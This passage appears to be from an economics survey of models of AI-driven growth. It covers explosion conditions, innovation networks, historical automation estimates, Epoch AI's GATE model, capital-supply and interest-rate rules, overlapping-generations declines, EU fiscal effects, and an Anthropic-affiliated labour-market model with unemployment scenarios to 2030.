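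This calculation assumes Cobb-Douglas production. If σ is below 1, capital's share falls as capital accumulates, which weakens the loop through investment. When production depends on scarce labour in this way, Trammell and Korinek's condition for an explosion through research alone is the stricter λ > β.

With a ratio of one third, automating research alone falls far short of that test. It raises long-run growth in technology only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. Growth could still surge before settling at that rate. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers worldwide. This capacity has doubled about every ten months. The surge could last long enough for AI to find ways to automate production too, which would make the acceleration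 permanent.

The average ratio may also be the wrong one for AI. In semiconductors, efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce, which implies a ratio of about 5 if the industry did not benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek find that the ratio for AI software is probably above 1 as well. But some research may need experiments that cannot run in parallel, which would limit the growth rate however many researchers there are. Progress may also depend on data that only real economic activity generates. Finally, faster innovation shortens the time before a rival's product replaces an inventor's own, so firms may invest less in research even when they could do more of it.

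### Feedback between research sectors

A single technology term, A, cannot represent an economy in which software improves much faster than medicine. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models an innovation network, in which progress in one research sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers, which can then improve both software and the next generation of chips. This technological feedback loop operates alongside an economic one, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research.

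The explosion condition adds up these effects. Let M(i,j) be the percentage by which new discoveries in sector i speed up when technology in sector j improves by 1 percent. These numbers form a matrix M, which can also have rows and columns for computing power and other capital that the economy accumulates. Growth explodes if

ρ(M) > 1

where ρ(M) is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, a single number for the strength of all the loops together. With only one sector, ρ(M) is equal to 1 + ε, so the condition is the same as before.

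Connections between sectors can make growth explode even when no sector could sustain an explosion by itself. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up discoveries by 0.5 percent in software and 0.6 percent in hardware, and a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds them up by 0.5 percent in hardware and 0.6 percent in software. Growth in each sector would fade if the other stood still, since 0.5 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, discoveries in both speed up by 1.1 percent, so ρ(M) is 1.1 and growth explodes.

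Davidson and his co-authors also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the result is a singularity within six years. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, so it doesn't show when AI companies will achieve it. The paper's conclusion that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion also depends on AI taking over the remaining tasks fast enough, and economists disagree most about how fast that will happen.

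### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look to the past for evidence on that speed. They use a task-based model and set σ at 0.3, lower than Acemoglu's 0.5, so weak links hold back output more. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers may change.

One of its results is that the moment of automation adds nothing to productivity. Firms switch a task to machines when the two costs become equal, so the first machine saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people improve slowly. TFP growth therefore has two parts:

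TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline includes people's own improvement at their tasks and other gains, such as better allocation of resources. For US private business since 1950, the annual figures are roughly

1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and this accounts for all of the growth.

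Most of the inputs come from official statistics, but Jones and Tonetti also needed the share of tasks that machines performed in each decade. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle perform. It then marked each task as automated or not at different dates and split partly automated tasks into smaller ones. The averages suggest that machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did switched to machines.

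Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had continued to improve after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did, but with σ at 0.3 those tasks' share of income would have shrunk, leaving capital with close to zero percent of income in 2023 instead of 42 percent.

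The 87 percent figure depends heavily on σ and on the language model's estimates of automation. It falls to 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at σ = 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell after 1950. The language model's estimates matter even more. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation contributed much. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary, which would reveal random errors but not a consistent tendency to overstate automation. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. This is plausible, because machines can often easily do tasks that people find hard, but nobody has tested it on these data.

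### Two simulations of the future

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add an idea equation with λ = 1 and β = 3, in line with Bloom and colleagues' ratio. Research uses a fixed share of total output, so automating the economy also automates research. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and as machines improve, firms give them more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research.

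The first simulation assumes that machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The second simulation treats the whole economy like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

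That exception has large effects in the long run. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but could never do the other 5 percent, output would rise about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. But in the slower simulation, the growth paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years, so nobody could tell from the next few decades of growth statistics which path the economy is on.

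Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of feedback in a number Φ, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1:

Φ = λ/β × [θ_L + s/(1−s) × θ_K]

Here θ_L and θ_K measure how strongly new ideas improve the performance of people and machines, respectively, at their tasks, and s is the long-run capital share, about 0.36. The factor s/(1−s) accounts for the loop from output to investment. For private business, θ_L is 0.5 and θ_K is 4.13, which gives a Φ of 0.95. For the computer industry, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

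The slower simulation is therefore much closer to an explosion than its 2.5 percent growth suggests. With population growth of 1 percent a year, its growth rate would approach 19 percent, though only in the very distant future. A long-run capital share of 0.38 would be enough to raise Φ above 1, and using Ekerdt and Wu's ratio of 0.6 instead would raise it to about 1.7. Jones and Tonetti's conclusion that growth accelerates slowly is much more robust than their conclusion that it never explodes in the first case, since even a Φ of 2.06 takes 40 years to produce a singularity.

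### Why one explosion takes six years and the other forty

These results come from models with a similar idea equation, and weaker feedback does not seem to explain the gap between them. In the one-sector formula, ε is about 0.6 for an economy that starts at 4.2 percent growth and explodes after 40 years, but only about 0.17 for one that starts at 100 percent and explodes after six years. The comparison is rough because neither paper uses that formula, but it suggests that the starting speed matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, which grows by 1 percent a year in 2020. The innovation network has a separate software sector, which progresses at the much faster pace of recent AI.

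The papers also treat automation differently. Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated from the start. Jones and Tonetti let the share of automated tasks rise gradually as machines improve, at a speed chosen to match history. In their model, weak links delay the explosion until machines have taken over nearly all the remaining tasks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes several features of an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti, all of which the later draft kept. One criticism is that the model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI. The innovation network has this loop, and the six-year result shows how much difference the loop could make. Coey also points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong incentives to direct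 research at the bottlenecks. If they succeed, the last human tasks could disappear much sooner than history suggests.

Another criticism is that AI may change the parameters. It may make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work, or help them choose better experiments, which would lower β or raise λ. Estimates based on past data would then understate the returns to future research. Coey's evidence for this is anecdotal so far, but Φ is so close to 1 that even a small improvement would matter.

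Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the existing model can already take over any task once they are good enough. Adding digital workers wouldn't settle the important question of how soon AI becomes good enough at the hardest tasks. Finally, Coey suggests letting people and machines work on a task together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer helps a worker whose task no machine can do only by making that task more valuable. If AI also makes such workers faster, weak links would limit growth less.

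### How strong the loops are now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback instead of assuming it. Their core loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, and from more capable AI back to faster improvement of algorithms. It sustains an acceleration on its own if

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

where each factor is a percentage change in one quantity for a 1 percent change in another. The return to research is the ratio λ/β again, which they measure by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort.

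To calibrate the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The loop passes the threshold if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work suggest that the gain has been around 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. The loop therefore has about 60 percent of the strength needed to pass the threshold, and there is evidence that it has been getting stronger.

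Progress can be very fast even if the loop is below the threshold. AI companies have also increased their staff two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The estimate implies that progress would slow if these inputs stopped growing. It doesn't contradict the six-year simulation, which assumes that AI already does all software research.

Both the 9 and the 15 percent are uncertain. There are no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI on their own research. An attempt to estimate whether researchers can substitute for computing power used in experiments was inconclusive. According to one estimate, experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. If experiments are a weak link, more capable AI will help less than engineers' reports suggest. The calibration also leaves out the economic loops,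 because Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger ones to work more slowly. Including these loops would make an acceleration easier to reach. If the core loop contributes 0.6, the economic loops would have to add 0.4 to reach it. Some economic loops already operate inside AI companies, where revenue from better models pays for more chips.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing needs to zero would double overall efficiency, but further progress would then depend entirely on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with faster software for running models, and less with designing new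 kinds of models.

An acceleration in AI research could also have little effect on GDP. AI might become extremely good at optimizing algorithms but remain much weaker at other work, perhaps because companies lack data on how people do that work. The core loop requires only skill at optimizing algorithms, while GDP depends on the other work too. The 9 percent estimate measures only the effect on AI research. A modeller who puts a faster rate of algorithmic progress directly into a production function assumes that AI's broader skills improve along with its skill at optimizing algorithms.

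## Modelling saving, investment and interest rates

Using AI to automate tasks requires investment in chips, data centres and machines, and so does AI research. A model therefore needs a rule for how much capital people supply and what return they require, and the choice of rule can determine whether workers gain or lose in the model.

### Who pays for the machines

In the ten-task example of automation, the wage rose 21 percent because the example assumed that savers would finance as many new machines as firms wanted at the old return on capital. The table shows the results for the same invented economy under other assumptions. Every quantity was 100 before AI arrived.

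| Rule for capital | Machines | Return per machine | Output | Wage | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock | 100 | 149 | 108 | 82 | 149 |
| Fixed saving rate | 119 | 127 | 119 | 98 | 150 |
| Upward-sloping supply | 135 | 111 | 126 | 111 | 150 |
| Far-sighted planner, or a given world interest rate | 149 | 100 | 132 | 121 | 149 |
| Overlapping generations, saving only from wages | 51 | 204 | 72 | 51 | 104 |

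In the first four rows, capital income rises by about half under every rule. Extra machines raise output, but they also lower the return on each machine, so in this example the additional output goes almost entirely to workers.

With a fixed saving rate, as in Solow's model, capital can grow only in line with output, so machines stay scarce and their owners keep a higher return. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses this rule in some of its simulations, where households save 2 percent of income and 1 percent of capital wears out each period. Here, a small difference in saving can change the wage a lot. If households in the ten-task economy saved 20 percent of income before AI, they would have to save 22.5 percent afterwards to get from the second row to the fourth, where the wage is 121 instead of 98.

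*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) derives the saving rate above which wages rise while automation is still under way. This rate is higher when automation is fast, covers many tasks, or displaces a lot of labour for a small gain in productivity. It is also higher if the economy already has a large capital stock, because increasing a large stock by a given percentage takes more investment.

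When the supply of capital slopes upward, savers provide more only at a higher return. The table assumes that a 1 percent higher return brings in 3 percent more machines. This assumption suits horizons of a few years, because chip factories and power stations are slow to build.

A far-sighted planner acting for a household that lives forever saves more whenever the return on capital is above the level that makes waiting worthwhile, until the return falls back to that level. A small country that can borrow at a given world interest rate gets the same wage and output without saving more. But if foreigners finance the new machines, part of the capital income goes abroad, so output overstates what residents gain.

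### Interest rates and growth

The level that makes waiting worthwhile depends on growth. A saver who gives up some consumption this year to have more next year has two reasons to hesitate. One is impatience, a preference for having things sooner. The other is that people who expect to be richer next year will value an extra unit of consumption less by then. The parameter θ measures how much less: when consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra unit falls by θ percent. People lend willingly only if the interest rate r compensates them for both:

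r = impatience + θ × growth of consumption per person

With impatience of 1 percent and θ = 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year requires an interest rate of 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 percent. Growth of 15 percent requires 1 + 1.5 × 15 = 23.5 percent. At any lower rate, people would try to borrow against their higher future incomes, but nobody would be willing to lend. With the same 15 percent growth, the required rate is 16 percent if θ = 1 and 31 percent if θ = 2. Because of this link between growth and interest rates, economists can also use market interest rates as evidence of expected growth.

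*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* contains the same equation in reverse, for an economy in which machines do all the work. If each unit of capital produces A units of output a year and a fraction δ of capital wears out, then

growth = (A − δ − impatience) ÷ θ

Suppose A is 0.285 and δ is 5 percent. The return after depreciation is then 23.5 percent and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, which requires the far-sighted household to save 70 percent of output. If households instead saved a fixed 20 percent, the economy would grow by only 0.7 percent a year with the same technology, because nearly all their saving would replace worn-out machines. A modeller who automates every task but keeps an ordinary saving rate therefore rules out such explosive growth by assumption.

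The equation also limits when a model can take the world interest rate as given. One country can borrow abroad without affecting that rate, but if AI speeds up growth everywhere, the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from, so the rate has to rise.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, puts a far-sighted planner in charge of AI investment. Each round of the model has five steps:

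1. **Compute investment.** The planner spends part of world output on chips, chip factories and data centres. Expanding quickly costs extra. For ordinary capital, adding I units to a stock of K costs I + aI²/(2K), where a sets the penalty for haste. If a is 2, for example, expanding the stock by 10 percent in a year makes each new unit 10 percent dearer, and expanding it by 50 percent makes each unit 50 percent dearer.
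2. **Algorithmic progress.** The planner also pays for research on hardware and software, with ideas that get harder to find. Better hardware improves only new chips, while better software improves every chip already installed. Computing power multiplied by software efficiency gives "effective compute".
3. **Automation.** Larger training runs increase the share of tasks that AI can do, roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, until AI can do them all. The remaining computing power runs the trained models as "digital workers".
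4. **Output.** People and digital workers perform the tasks, with a σ of about 0.6 between tasks, and combine them with capital and, if the user wants, a fixed resource such as land. Since the planner can add digital workers by buying chips, the economy gradually approaches the one above in which machines do all the work.
5. **Reinvestment.** The planner divides output between consumption and further investment to make the discounted value of all future consumption as large as possible.

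In its launch post, also called *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI reports that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year. Even with modest returns to research, the world in the model accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In the default run, which Potlogea and Ho describe in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent at about 50 to 70 percent automation. World output grows by 23 percent in 2027, which they call "far too aggressive to be plausible".

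The planner's investment explains much of this speed. In the default run, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is 24 percent of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. Because the planner knows in advance that automation will succeed, it is worth giving up a great deal of consumption to get there sooner.

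Potlogea and Ho tested three changes that make the model more conservative. In the first, the planner underrates the benefits of research, as a company might when competitors can copy its discoveries. In the second, the planner believes there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks. Together these two changes reduce initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, almost entirely because of the uncertainty. The third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and explosive growth still arrives around full automation. Growth also usually accelerates greatly even if tasks are harder to substitute for one another.

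These tests support GATE's results for growth at a given level of automation more than its dates for reaching that level. The dates depend on far more investment than investors have committed, even in the cautious version. Potlogea and Ho treat this gap partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see problems the model misses. Epoch AI says GATE's predictions are not Epoch AI's own forecasts, and its *Impact Report 2025* lists calibration to real-world data as further work.

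GATE also has no prices, wages or interest rates, so it cannot show how workers and owners of capital divide the gains. With the parameter values used above, the equation for interest rates gives a rough estimate of the interest rate the default run would require, which is 35.5 percent if consumption grows by 23 percent a year.

### What the reviewers asked for

Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, calls the planner a reasonable place to start. He notes that, with complete markets, competitive firms would make the same choices as the planner except in research, because they do not receive all the benefits of their discoveries. He asks for "wedges", meaning taxes, subsidies or other distortions that move investment away from the planner's choice. GATE's option to undervalue research is one wedge, but it only reduces investment. Companies racing for a monopoly might invest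 more than the planner would, and they ignore the risks that AI creates for everyone else.

Golub's other main request is that the paper spell out how the cost of training models relates to the cost of running them, called inference. GATE assumes that a larger model can need proportionally less computing power to perform a complex task, yet companies generally charge the most per unit of text for their largest models. Both can be true if a large model solves the task in fewer steps, or if the price includes part of the training cost. The relationship matters for investment because the planner must decide whether to use chips to train a better model or to run more copies of the existing one. Golub also doubts that one fixed number can describe how AI and people complement each other, since AI might begin by doing routine work for experts and end by replacing or supervising them.

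Ryan Greenblatt, the other outside reviewer, thinks GATE improves on earlier models in how it represents the investment of automation earnings in new chip factories. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin are more critical in Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and they find little justification for the curve that links computing power to automation or for the assumption that AI starts with 10 percent of tasks.

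Potlogea and Ho conclude that economists should take explosive growth seriously but hold any view of it with moderate confidence. They point out that GATE leaves out slow adoption, the need for robots and the market power of AI companies, all of which would reduce growth. The model also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would increase growth.

### When lower wages shrink the capital stock

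A planner responds to scarce capital by saving more. In an overlapping-generations model, people work and save when young and live on their savings when old. The interest-rate equation still describes each person's choices, but it does not determine the long-run return on capital, because people who are not yet born cannot save today.

The bottom row of the ten-task table shows how AI can eventually reduce output. Workers save a fixed share of their wages, and these savings pay for the next generation's machines. AI first raises output from 100 to 108 but cuts the wage to 82, so the next generation has 18 percent fewer machines. Output then falls to 96, 83 and 72. By the end, machines are so scarce that people again do almost all of the task that AI had taken over. Output falls this far because nobody saves out of capital income and because, at σ = 0.5, workers cannot easily substitute for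 missing machines.

In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues developed this mechanism for software. They conclude that smart machines can eventually leave everyone worse off, although well-designed redistribution can prevent it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas explains their model. Capital and computer code produce one good, called "corn", while people provide services that machines cannot, called "prayers". Some workers can write code, and the others can only provide services.

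Technology improves by making code last longer. At first this makes programmers more valuable, so their wages, saving and investment rise. But as old code accumulates, firms need fewer programmers to write new code. Programmers move into services, where they push down everyone's wages. Young people then save less and the capital stock shrinks.

In a simulation where the saving propensity is 0.2, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. Capital ends up 65 percent lower, wages 25 percent lower and long-run welfare 16.5 percent lower. With a saving propensity of 0.85, the same technology makes people permanently better off. The two values are too far apart to show how much saving an economy needs to avoid the decline.

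The simulated decline comes from too little saving, unlike a slump caused by too little spending, and it can happen even if everyone acts rationally. The first generation gains and later generations lose. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and future generations when saving is low, when consumers readily switch between automated and other goods, and when workers depend heavily on traditional capital. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots do lasting harm while large ones bring lasting gains, so a decline after the early stages of automation would not prove that more automation makes things worse.

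Imas considers an actual fall in output unlikely. Each period of the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments and pension funds plenty of time to react, and a public investment fund could save on behalf of people whose wages had fallen. Owners of AI capital may also save much of their growing income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when this saving could finance further automation.

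The risk also appears in models without overlapping generations. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models people who save as a precaution against risks they cannot insure against. When automation lowers the income of less skilled workers, their consumption and the economy's capital end up lower than they would be without automation. In a scenario with larger productivity gains, output, consumption and capital all rise. The result also depends on who owns the profits from automation and how easily workers can retrain.

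### An ageing population

Not all overlapping-generations models give pessimistic results. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models a closed economy in which workers' savings pay for both ordinary capital and a separate stock of AI capital. Better AI makes firms want more capital, which raises the return on capital. Longer lives make people save more for retirement, which lowers that return. A modeller who leaves out ageing could therefore overstate how far AI will push up interest rates.

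Wages rise after the AI improvement as long as the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is below about 3, and Yango sets it at 2. AI then makes each hour of work more valuable, even though it can replace workers in some tasks, so young people earn and save more. This reverses the mechanism in *Robots Are Us*, in which lower wages reduce young people's saving.

Yango calls an elasticity above 3 empirically implausible, but this judgement rests mostly on estimates of how earlier kinds of capital replaced labour. The AI improvement in the model also fades over time, whereas the code in *Robots Are Us* keeps accumulating. The sizes of the effects are less reliable than their directions, because the model uses annual depreciation rates even though one generation replaces another each period.

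### Capital supply and public budgets

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, show what happens when only the model's rule for capital changes. They study the European Union, where taxes take about 37 percent of labour income but only about 20 percent of capital income. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent if firms can rent capital at a given world price and public services expand with demand.

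| Source of capital | Wage | Deficit if public services follow demand | Deficit if public services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World market, residents own all capital | +2.8% | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |
| Fixed stock | −9 to −10% | +0.47 points | −0.34 points |
| World market, foreigners own all new capital and pay tax at home | +2.8% | +2.9 points | +2.9 points |
| World market, foreigners own all new capital and pay tax in the EU | +2.8% | +0.8 points | +0.2 points |

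The deficit figures are in percentage points of value added. In the first row, capital income grows by 23 percent and wages by 2.8 percent. Because the government taxes capital income more lightly than wages, its revenue grows more slowly than the economy. With a fixed stock of capital, machines become more expensive, and the saving from automating a task shrinks from 20 percent to 3 or 4 percent. Wages fall, as in the ten-task example. This makes public services cheaper to provide, so the deficit rises by less than in the first row, even though workers do much worse.

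Foreign ownership leaves wages unchanged but can more than triple the rise in the deficit. European governments don't collect consumption taxes on income that goes abroad, or capital taxes if the owners pay those in their own countries. Wages depend on how much capital arrives and at what price. Tax revenue also depends on who owns the capital, so budget forecasts require ownership data that wage forecasts don't.

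With an upward-sloping supply of capital, the wage would lie between those in the first two rows of the table. The starting rental rate, which includes depreciation, is 15.8 percent a year. Based on the paper's wage equation, the whole wage gain would disappear if automation pushed that rate up to about 16.1 percent. With θ = 1.5, consumption growth only 0.2 percentage points faster would raise the interest rate by the same 0.3 points. Bastani and colleagues warn that the world rental rate could rise if many economies automate at once.

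## Adding unemployment and slow adoption

When AI took over a task in the ten-task economy and firms could not add machines, the wage fell by 18 percent. Nobody was out of work, because firms wanted to employ everyone at the lower wage. In any model whose labour market clears, the wage adjusts in this way however many tasks AI takes over. If machines did nine of the ten tasks, the wage would move until firms wanted every worker, either for the tenth task or in place of a machine. Some people might refuse to work for so little, but economists count them as having chosen not to work. These models therefore rule out, by assumption, involuntary unemployment, in which people want a job at the going wage and can't find one.

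A model can represent unemployment only if some adjustment is slow. Workers may need time to find new jobs, or wages may fall too slowly for firms to keep everyone in their old ones. The number of people affected at once depends on how fast firms adopt AI.

### Job losses and job finding

The standard model of job search comes from Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, who shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for their work on it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010) starts from the observation that buyers and sellers often have trouble finding each other. In the labour market, unemployed people and vacant jobs therefore exist at the same time.

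Suppose a fraction s of employed people lose their jobs each month, and a fraction f of unemployed people find one. The unemployment rate u is stable when the two flows are equal, so that s(1 − u) = fu. Rearranging gives

u = s/(s + f)

If the monthly job-loss rate, s, is 2 percent and the monthly job-finding rate, f, is 30 percent, unemployment settles at 0.02/0.32, or 6.25 percent. If AI raises job loss to 3 percent and lowers job finding to 20 percent, unemployment eventually rises to 0.03/0.23, or about 13 percent. Either change alone would raise it to 9.1 percent. With both changes, most of the increase comes quickly. Unemployment reaches 9.9 percent after three months and 12.7 percent after a year.

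A single wave of layoffs has no lasting effect in this formula. If 30 percent of unemployed people find work each month, fewer than 2 percent of those laid off are still looking for their first new job a year later. Unemployment stays high only if layoffs continue or if finding a job becomes harder.

Finding a job does become harder when many people search at once. Economists describe this with a matching function, which gives the number of hires for any number of searchers, S, and job openings, v. Korinek and colleagues use the form

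hires = 0.76 × S × v ÷ (S^1.27 + v^1.27)^(1/1.27)

With 100 searchers and 100 openings, employers make about 44 hires in a month. If the number of searchers rises to 400 and openings stay at 100, hires rise only to 67, and each searcher's chance of being hired that month falls from 44 to 17 percent. Korinek and colleagues avoid the more common Cobb-Douglas form because it can produce more hires than there are openings.

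### A model with two groups of workers

Their model covers the US economy up to 2030 and combines task-based production with slow job search and wages that adjust slowly. It comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. An Anthropic co-founder leads the institute. According to Anthropic, Korinek joined on leave from the University of Virginia, and SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* reports that Jones is on leave from Stanford to work there.

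The authors work for Anthropic, which has a financial interest in how people judge AI's prospects and publicly predicts dramatic progress within two years. Some of the model's starting values also come from data on how people use Claude. But the paper gives all 44 equations and the parameter values, so outsiders can rerun the model with other assumptions. Several outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, although Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

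The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations and everyone else. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of workers. The other group includes workers in construction, cleaning, transport and similar jobs, which AI does not directly affect in the model. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Savers supply 3 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in its rental rate.

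A scenario consists of paths for five quantities that describe AI, plus two settings for the labour market:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI* | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks that uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
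| New tasks for workers per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Labour market* | | | |
| Weight of a job search in the other group of occupations | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI affecting 14 percent of tasks and firms using it for a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent figure comes from Claude usage. The one-tenth share is a judgement based partly on a Census Bureau survey, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Because the scenarios start from the same point, almost all their differences appear after 2027, and current statistics cannot rule out any of them.

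The weight on job search represents the difficulty of changing occupation. An unemployed software engineer counts as one searcher for cognitive jobs but only a fraction of a searcher for work as an electrician. Korinek and colleagues estimate the normal fraction at 0.17 from US data for 2010–19, when 19 percent of job-finders from cognitive occupations moved to the other group and 11 percent moved the opposite way. Unemployed managers and professionals switch much less often than sales and office staff, so a fraction fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. The extreme scenario assumes that the fraction would be 0.04 if a large part of the cognitive workforce had to move at once.

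This assumption severely limits how quickly displaced cognitive workers can find jobs in the other group. The matching function caps a full searcher's chance of finding a job at 76 percent a month. With a weight of 0.04, a displaced cognitive worker's chance of finding a job in the other group is therefore at most about 3 percent a month, however many jobs employers there advertise. With the normal weight of 0.17, the cap would be 13 percent.

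### How displacement becomes unemployment

Each month, the model calculates the wage at which firms would employ all cognitive workers, including those who have lost their jobs. The actual cognitive wage moves only part of the way towards this level, and half of any gap remains after a year. Economists call this real wage rigidity because pay adjusts slowly even relative to prices. At the actual wage, firms want fewer cognitive workers than they have. They don't replace workers who quit, and they lay others off only if that isn't enough. Meanwhile, firms advertise jobs in the other occupations, and the matching function determines how many people they hire.

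In normal times about 7 percent of cognitive workers quit each year, so firms can shrink at roughly that rate without layoffs. Under the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent in three and a half years, which firms could also manage without layoffs. Unemployment can still rise, because people who quit or lose a job for other reasons find fewer openings. A modeller who looks for AI's effects only in layoff statistics could miss this rise.

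| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, relative to no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, relative to no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
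| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Wages rise so much in the other occupations because their tasks are weak links. When cognitive work becomes cheap, the economy needs more building, care and transport to go with it, but few displaced workers move into those jobs. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by about 13 percent of the labour force and unemployment rises by 8 percentage points, so jobs elsewhere replace a little over a third of the lost cognitive jobs. In the substantial scenario, they replace about two thirds.

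Total labour income in the extreme scenario is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Total pay to cognitive workers falls by 31 percent. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up their loss and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off than without AI. Korinek and colleagues note that no past technological change has led to transfers on this scale.

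### The survey

The median answers of the 10,980 US adults produce results close to the substantial scenario, but the method leaves some doubt about what the respondents expect. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked them when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

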